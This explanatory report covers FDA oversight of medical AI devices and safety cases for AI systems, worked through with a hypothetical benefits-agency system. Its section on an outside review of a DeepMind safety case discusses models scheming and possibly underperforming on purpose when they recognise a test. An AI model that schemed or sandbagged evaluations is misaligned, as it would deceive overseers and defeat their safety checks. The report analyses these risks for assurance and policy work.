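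In April 2026 the FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, quotes the agency's reasoning that a past clearance does not show that a company is good at developing such devices, or that its next one will work. The agency had looked at every submission it cleared under one product code over several years. It had put all of them on hold at some point, each time partly because of problems with the test methods or results, even though many of the companies already had an authorised device of this kind. This is good evidence that the review improves what companies submit, and it is also evidence against accepting a developer's experience in place of testing.

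A low-risk device can need less evidence, as the defence says. But if companies matched evidence to risk, the riskiest devices should have the strongest studies, and Wu and colleagues did not find a prospective study for any of the 54 devices they classed as high-risk. Similarity to an older device is convincing when the change is small and the older device has a good trial behind it. If the older device reached the market on a retrospective test at one hospital, a comparison with it has the same weakness as that test.

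### Changes approved in advance

The FDA traditionally reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A learning system may improve with every retraining, but each significant change could need a new submission. To solve this, the agency proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The plan states in advance which changes a company may make to its device and how the company will test each one.

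FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the August 2025 guidance, recommends three parts. Suppose the maker of an eye-disease system wants to retrain it every year on new photographs from the same camera, to reduce false alarms. The process would work roughly like this:

1. The company describes the change: annual retraining, with the same camera, the same disease and the same kind of patient.
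2. It describes the method. This covers where the new photographs will come from, who will grade them, how many it will keep back for testing, and what sensitivity and specificity the new version must reach. It also covers how the company will release the update and tell users.
3. It assesses the impact. Fewer false alarms might mean more missed cases of faint disease, so the company explains how the test would reveal that.
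4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device.
5. After authorisation, the company retrains and tests the system. If the new version passes, the company can release it without a new submission. If it fails, the old version stays in use.

Retraining the system to reduce false alarms would be a permitted change here. The company would need a new submission to teach it to detect glaucoma as well, because that would give the device a new intended use, which the old trial did not properly test.

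If such a plan only requires each version to be about as good as the last, quality can slip a little with every update, so the plan should compare each version with the one the FDA originally reviewed. The law similarly requires another company that uses the device as its point of comparison in a 510(k) submission to compare against the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The company updating the device also needs fresh test photographs for each version.

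The idea would suit the benefits agency well. A minister could approve a plan for annual retraining on recent files, with a fixed test and a fixed limit on errors. The plan would not cover a court ruling on the meaning of "unable".

Few companies use these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a letter in *JAMA Health Forum* by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA between 2023 and 2025 had an authorised plan. For those 43 devices, 83% of the records reported a method for making and testing the changes, and 72% reported an assessment of the changes' impact.

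Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers are still unidentified. Some companies may not intend to retrain their devices. The gaps in the records may come from incomplete public documents rather than incomplete plans, but outsiders still cannot check unpublished test methods.

### Monitoring after authorisation

The FDA has become more explicit that testing before sale is not enough. In its September 2025 request for public comments, it noted that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks. According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, the agency said these methods are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions.

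Yoo and Bailey explain in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that the FDA, in draft guidance from January 2025, expects companies to watch for changes in patients, in disease patterns and in the equipment that produces a device's inputs, and to have a plan for correcting any loss of accuracy. The FDA also expects results for separate groups of patients. The guidance is still a draft, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA aims to finish it in the 2027 fiscal year. Even final guidance does not bind companies. Congress has asked the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices in use.

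It is also unclear who should monitor medical AI. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that companies should supply products that keep working well but that this is "not always happening". Large academic hospitals check their AI tools closely, but a small clinic that bought IDx-DR because it had no eye specialist would have difficulty finding out which patients the software missed.

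### Software that advises a doctor

Some medical software needs no authorisation. In 2016 Congress changed the definition of a device to exclude certain programs that give recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent updates to its guidance on decision-support software as somewhat deregulatory. Scott, Prebula and Kontos, in *AI as health care*, welcome the looser oversight because they think it supports innovation.

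The exclusion makes sense for a program that warns of a drug interaction and cites a guideline the doctor can look up. It is riskier for a learned score, because a doctor who could review a recommendation may still accept it when it is wrong, as radiologists did in the mammography experiment. A company that relies on a doctor's review to make its software safe should therefore have to test doctors using the software.

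Harrison.ai argued in its petition to the FDA that radiologists readily notice when a change makes such software less safe or effective. In refusing the petition, the FDA replied that doctors may not know the true state of the disease until a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis. For example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether an alarm about a suspicious mammogram is correct.

### Generative AI

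As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, MedTech Dive reported. Such a device produces text or images, and the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on the problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

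The FDA's discussion paper suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how harmful a wrong output would be. This is a more precise version of the argument that evidence should match risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the approach on behalf of industry. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the paper does not indicate how much evidence each level of risk would require.

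The FDA is considering an approach to evidence modelled on how doctors qualify. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes two stages. The company would first test the device on benchmarks of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance on real patients' records, with people acting as patients, or in a "shadow deployment", the same as the silent run proposed for the benefits agency.

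The second stage deserves more weight than the first. Examinations work for doctors partly because a doctor who answers a hard question correctly can usually still answer it when it is reworded. Language models do this less reliably, as shown by the experiment in which harmless rewording changed about one medical answer in seven. Lenz points to a more basic gap in the paper, which does not explain how companies should work out the pass mark.

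Many of these devices will also run on another company's model, which that company may update at any time. The FDA holds that the device's maker must evaluate the finished product. It has asked how makers could detect such updates, and suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency. That information would help the FDA understand the model, but only a new test would show whether an update had changed the device's answers.

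The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. The TEMPO pilot programme already lets some companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One of them, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to offer cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and plans to draft guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

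The trade is reasonable for errors that people notice quickly and can reverse, such as a mistake in a draft report that a doctor corrects before signing, but poor for a missed cancer, which may stay hidden for years.

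## Safety cases for AI systems

When the FDA reviews a medical device, it largely decides what evidence the company must supply. A safety case leaves more of that choice to the developers, who must argue that their evidence is enough. This is useful for learning systems because regulators often don't know in advance which tests would be convincing. But it also lets developers build an argument around whatever evidence they already have.

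### Where safety cases come from

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally told companies which design rules to follow. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, and critics thought it did not encourage companies to assess their systems' safety comprehensively (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). In industries such as nuclear power and rail, a regulator may now have to approve a safety case before a company can build or operate a facility. The UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it acquires.

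Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into its scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope covers the system and its operating conditions, which this report has called S and C. The objectives define "safe enough" and can include a maximum failure rate. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, which is the opposite of the presumption that helped the Post Office convict its sub-postmasters.

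Safety cases are judged against a standard, "safe enough", rather than fixed rules. They can therefore cover a technology that nobody foresaw, but two reviewers may judge the same case differently. Fixed rules are easier to check, and outsiders can more easily see whether the regulator has applied them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

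### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a common format, a safety case has a top claim, smaller claims that support it, evidence for the smallest claims, and arguments that explain why each step follows. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer claims that it could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within another five days, and they shut the system down within one more day.

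The three periods add up to seven days only if no time passes between the steps, so the developer has to add a side-claim, also called a warrant, that each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. Once this claim is written down, a reviewer can question it, for example by asking what happens if the monitoring team raises the alarm on a Friday night.

An objection that could undo part of the argument is a defeater, and defeaters come in three types:

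- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as an attack that went unnoticed for three days.
- An undermining defeater challenges the evidence itself. Perhaps the staff who timed the shutdown drill recorded the wrong times.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but challenges what follows from it. The recorded times may be right, but if the staff knew about the drill in advance, they may be slower in a real emergency.

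### Proposals for advanced AI

Buhl and colleagues propose safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. In their example, a system should have less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, showing this through use alone would take about 30 million years without such an event. Their sketch therefore relies on an inability argument, in which the developer tests whether the model has certain dangerous abilities and argues that without them it could not cause such an event even if it tried.

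The benefits agency, by contrast, can count its system's errors directly because they are common enough to measure. But it can't use an inability argument, because it has to show that the system does something well.

In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began sketching safety cases for models more advanced than those that existed then. It thought full cases for such models were not yet possible because they depended on unsolved research problems. It expected developers to combine experiments, mathematics and evidence about how a company works with the results of red teams, groups who try to break the safety measures. A red team's failure to break them is good evidence only if the team was skilled and had a reason to try hard, so the developer also has to argue that it was and did.

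A safety case also has to state which decision it supports. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked case for a coding agent, written to help a manager decide whether to fund more work. The case shows only that a convincing argument could exist once the planned controls and evidence are in place. A minister could reasonably use such a case to fund a trial of the benefits system, but not to let the system refuse claims.

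### What developers and laws require in late 2026

The main AI laws rely more on company policies than on safety cases. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes developers' safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A framework is a company's general plan for managing the risks of its models. Buhl and colleagues point out that to make a safety case, a developer must show both that it followed its framework and why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

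The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its systems will not cause several kinds of catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unless its competitors do too, but it does promise to publish Risk Reports, with some redactions, that assess the overall risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic could therefore conclude in a Risk Report that a risk is substantial but worth taking, which it could not conclude in a safety case.

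The policy provides for outside experts to review some of these reports. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. The company still proposes the reviewers, but the Trust's role gives them some independence from the managers whose work they assess.

### A safety case for the benefits system

Suppose the benefits agency makes this top claim: on first claims filed by adults this year, the system applies the "unable to work" test at least as accurately as trained officials. It could support the claim like this:

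| Supporting claim | Evidence | Objection most likely to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The reference answers are correct in law often enough for a fair comparison | Panel members who made none of the training decisions answer separately, without seeing the system's answers | The panel and the trained officials learned the same mistake from the same manual |
| 2. The system makes no more errors than trained officials, overall and in each named group | Both decide the same random sample, plus extra files from small groups | The system does worse on a group that the agency did not name |
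| 3. Claims in use will be like the claims in the test | A silent run on live claims | Advisers change how they write claims once the system's answers count |
| 4. The system decides on grounds that the statute allows | Paired tests, and files whose outcome depends on one condition | A forbidden ground has an effect through a fact that nobody altered |
| 5. The system in use is the one the agency tested | A locked version, with a log of every change | A supplier updates the language model that reads the medical reports |

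The agency also needs a side-claim that these five claims together establish the top claim. A reviewer might object, for example, that none of them covers files that the scanning software cut short.

The objection to claim 1 is the most serious, because it would also spoil the evidence for claim 2. Suppose the manual wrongly requires officials to ignore pain that no scan can explain. The panel and the trained officials would then refuse the same claimants, and a system that treated pain correctly would appear less accurate than the officials. The agency could ask tribunal judges, who don't use the manual, to decide some of the files on which the panel was unanimous. If the judges often disagreed with the panel, claim 1 would fail.

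"Accurate" also changes meaning, from agreeing with the panel in claim 2 to being right in law in the top claim. Barrett and colleagues list this kind of shift, called equivocation, among the fallacies that developers should check for. Claim 1 connects the two meanings, so the agency can't treat it as a formality.

For claim 2, a random sample of about 300 files could be enough if the system is clearly better than officials, but only about 12 of them would come from manual workers over 55. The agency could test 300 more files from that group, or let officials keep deciding the group's claims. The second option would repair the argument by narrowing the safety case's top claim, which is acceptable as long as the agency actually sends those workers' claims to officials.

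A silent run can't resolve the objection to claim 3, so the agency could first let the system decide one claim in twenty and have the panel check a random sample of those decisions before expanding its use. Some doubt would remain, because advisers may not bother to adapt until the system decides most claims.

Claim 4 is included because a low error rate doesn't show that each decision rests on the claimant's own circumstances. Paired tests can miss bias that works through occupation, so the agency should also check whether the system wrongly refuses claimants in some occupations, such as cleaning, more often than in others.

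For claim 5, the agency could require its supplier to announce updates, and could also run the same 500 old files through the system every night. Unexpected differences in the answers would suggest that the system had changed. An update that affected only unusual files might still go unnoticed.

### Combining confidence in the claims

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a method for judging such arguments in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The developer first builds the argument so that, as far as possible, each conclusion must be true if the claims beneath it are true. The developer and its reviewers then search for defeaters and try to resolve them. Finally, someone with authority decides whether to accept the doubts that remain.

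In the second stage, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim above it. If nobody has investigated whether the panel's manual is wrong, the agency has to answer the objection, change the system or the argument, or ask the minister to accept the risk openly. It can't treat the objection as a 5% doubt and carry on.

Only then does the method attach probabilities to the claims. Suppose the agency is 95% confident in each of its five claims. If the doubts are independent, its confidence that all five are true is:

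0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 77%

In the worst case, no two of the five claims can be false together, so the five doubts of 5% add up to 25% and leave 75% confidence. Barrett and colleagues describe this sum as exact when the doubts are independent, but it is exact only in this case. Confidence would stay at 95% if a single mistake would make all five claims false at once.

The side-claim that the five parts are enough needs its own probability. If that is also 95%, confidence in the whole argument falls to about 74% if the doubts are independent and 70% in the worst case. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the agency would need about 99.2% confidence in each of the six parts.

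Barrett and colleagues did this calculation for their seven-day example, a seven-part fragment of a much larger case, and found that each part would need about 99.3%. With the lower probabilities they had assumed for illustration, multiplying gave an overall confidence of about 20%. Adding the doubts and subtracting the total from 100% gave a figure below zero, which they rounded up to zero.

### Why the figures can mislead

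The result looks more precise than the numbers used to calculate it. Claim 2 is based on a statistical test, but the test's 95% confidence level is not a 95% probability that the claim is true. The 95% for the other four claims is mostly judgement. If a more cautious official gave all five claims 90%, the result would fall from 77% to 59%, assuming the doubts are independent, and no experiment could settle which official was right.

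A more careful argument can also get a lower score. If the agency splits claim 3 into separate claims about illnesses, the law and the behaviour of advisers, and is 95% confident in each, the argument has seven claims and the product falls from 77% to 70%, although nothing about the system has changed. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the figures by hand to allow for this, but assessors can then also adjust them to give the answer a manager wants.

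The 77% is the probability that every part of the argument holds, not the probability that the system is as accurate as officials. If a supplier updated the language model without telling anyone, claim 5 would be false, but the system might still be more accurate than the officials.

Multiplying probabilities can also make a case look too strong when two pieces of evidence support the same claim. If each of two tests leaves a 10% chance that the claim is false, and their mistakes are independent, multiplying gives a 1% chance that both are misleading. If both tests used the same mistaken panel, that chance could be as high as 10%. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses different formulas for independent and dependent evidence.

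Their method also separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. With r results in favour and s against, it usually sets belief at r/(r + s + 2), disbelief at s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty at 2/(r + s + 2). Nine good results out of ten give 75% belief, 8% disbelief and 17% uncertainty. With 900 out of 1,000, uncertainty falls to 0.2%. A single figure of 90% would hide that difference, as it did in the Canadian assessment of unemployment benefits. But the formula doesn't account for results that came from the wrong kind of case, so somebody still has to judge how much uncertainty to add for that.

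Barrett and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities with several language models instead of a panel of experts, because others could reproduce the figures more easily. But the models could also make the same mistake every time. Practitioners seem to distrust such figures in general. In interviews with 19 of them, which Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

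Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values mean little and recommend using them for comparison. Suppose the agency is 95% confident in four claims but only 70% confident in claim 3, which gives a product of 57%. Raising claim 3 to 90% would increase the product to 73%, while raising claim 5 from 95% to 99% would increase it only to 59%. The agency should therefore spend its money on claim 3, and this would still be true if the numbers changed by a fairly large amount.

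### Nimrod and the case that confirmed what people believed

On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel touched a hot pipe on an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, completed only about a year earlier. In *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) found that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

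The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The inquiry, as quoted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concluded that this assumption had reduced the safety case to a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed because the aircraft were getting older and the RAF had been flying them more intensively since the late 1990s, so much of the record came from different operating conditions.

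Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks unresolved or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed one of the aircraft. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their base had helped to write it, and few there knew it existed. Haddon-Cave also criticises military safety cases in general, because they are written to show that equipment is safe rather than to find out how it might not be, and because audits check the process rather than the substance.

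The most damaging criticism of safety cases is that a team that expects a system to be safe can always find evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" if used properly, and recommended keeping them but renaming them "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later reviewed risk cases and rejected them. A new name would probably have changed little unless different people had written the documents.

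Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team writing the case search for defeaters first, then experts elsewhere in the organisation, then outsiders. They cite an outside review that found a missile defence system was vulnerable to accidental launch. The benefits agency could ask advisers who represent claimants to write the objections, because they see the refusals that officials never hear about again. It should pay these critics the same whether or not the system goes into use.

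### An outside review of a Google DeepMind case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind said that a model would need both basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini lacked these abilities.

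*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by one research team or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A reviewer who doesn't know the conditions of use can't judge whether the tests match them.

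The reviewers also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which DeepMind had used to argue that an AI would need exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses of about $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty code, but this example is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers themselves had set for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model would succeed, but they undermine the premise by showing that one approved change can cause enormous damage without any stealth.

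The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model recognised it was being tested and underperformed on purpose. Developers also want their models to understand their own situation better, so an argument that a model lacks this ability may not hold for long.

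Some of the criticism depends on the standard the reviewers chose. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and judged it as if it supported deployment. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, and some of the faults they listed were departures from the Assurance 2.0 format. But the missing definitions would be a problem in any format. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, and could identify the weak premise only because DeepMind had written it down.

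### Are the foundations sound?

Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the name and reputation of safety cases without many of the methods that earned that reputation. In older industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, whereas in AI it mostly concerns the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

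They also find faults in published examples. One safety case about cyberattacks has evidence directly beneath a claim, with no argument connecting the two. Other researchers have suggested turning arguments from safety cases into fixed standards, which would remove the flexibility that was the reason for using safety cases.

One reply is that the proposals are more varied than this suggests. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss developing and updating a case throughout a system's life. A deeper difficulty is that careful design is weaker evidence about a learning system than about an engine. An engineer can calculate how thick a turbine blade must be, but nobody can calculate from the training data how a model will decide the roofer's claim. More of the evidence will therefore have to come from testing the finished system.

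The criticism still matters for the benefits agency, because some serious faults begin before any test. The agency trained its system on its own officials' old decisions, so the system may have copied their mistakes. If the agency had started its safety case when it chose that training data, it would have checked how often those officials were wrong before anyone built the system. By the time of release, it might have spent so much on the system that it was reluctant to find out.

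Other critics think developers should collect evidence and estimate the risk rather than write an argument for safety, because writing one encourages them to think like advocates. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case develops from a risk assessment, and that the critics are describing "paper safety", the kind of exercise that failed on the Nimrod. That is a fair defence of the method, but a reviewer who has only the finished document can't tell which kind of exercise produced it.

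### Will companies make demanding safety cases?

A company that can't show that its next model is safe enough has to delay it, weaken its standard or go ahead anyway. If the missing evidence would take years to collect, the company could lose its place among the leading developers by waiting. Sceptics therefore doubt that companies will make high-assurance cases, which show that the risk of catastrophe is very low, or that they will stop if they can't.

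Anthropic's recent history supports the sceptics. GovAI reports that the company's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The new policy's lead author accepts in an online post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic would pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

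Anthropic argues in its defence that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. This may be true, but every developer that considers itself careful can make the same argument, so it cannot show that any particular company should continue. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. That would remove much of the competitive penalty if the rules covered all the leading developers.

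The benefits agency is under much less pressure, because no rival will take its claimants if it waits another year, and its officials can keep deciding claims in the meantime. If it can't make a convincing safety case, it has little excuse for using the system.

### Updating a case in use

A safety case can become wrong after it is written. Engineers can help keep it current by attaching a measurable warning sign, called a safety performance indicator, to a claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulation of a car that has to detect traffic cones. The software examined ten video frames at a time and recorded a violation for each frame in which the car missed at least half of the nearby cones. Confidence in the detector rose slowly while there were no violations, fell immediately when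 there was one, and then slowly recovered.

If the benefits agency only added new results to old ones, it would react too slowly to a sudden rise in errors. Suppose its panel has checked 1,000 decisions and found 20 errors, a rate of 2%. The next week, it finds 10 errors in 50 decisions. The overall error rate rises only to 2.9%, but that week's rate is 20%, so something has probably gone wrong. Under a rule like the one in the simulation, the agency's confidence in claim 3 would drop immediately.

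Herd, Heinemann and colleagues make clear that the size of the drop is a design choice, not a calculation from the laws of probability. The resulting figure is therefore a warning signal, and the agency should not quote it to a tribunal as the probability that the system is reliable. The simulation software always had the cones' true positions, whereas the agency has to wait for its panel to decide each file, and the panel won't flag a mistake that it also makes.

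### Does the record support the claim?

A safety case covers the system as a whole, but the roofer will want to know what happened in one decision. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how well automated methods judge whether an AI agent's records answer questions about a particular decision, such as who acted, with what authority and under which policy. Solozobov removed or damaged information in some of the benchmark's 64 artificial cases.

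Methods that checked only whether a certain kind of record existed often overclaimed, meaning they concluded more than the records supported. Checking for an activity log or for the expected data format led to overclaims in 75% of cases, and checking for a ledger of actions did in 50%. A method that examined each question separately never overclaimed, but its average accuracy was only about 56%. Avoiding overclaims alone is easy, because a program could always answer "not enough evidence."

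Solozobov used fixed rules to generate both the cases and the correct answers, so the percentages don't show how often real organisations make this mistake. But the agency in the benefits case could easily make it with claim 5, by citing millions of log entries as evidence that it used the tested version. If the entry for the roofer's claim has a date and a decision but no version number, the log can't show which version refused the claim.
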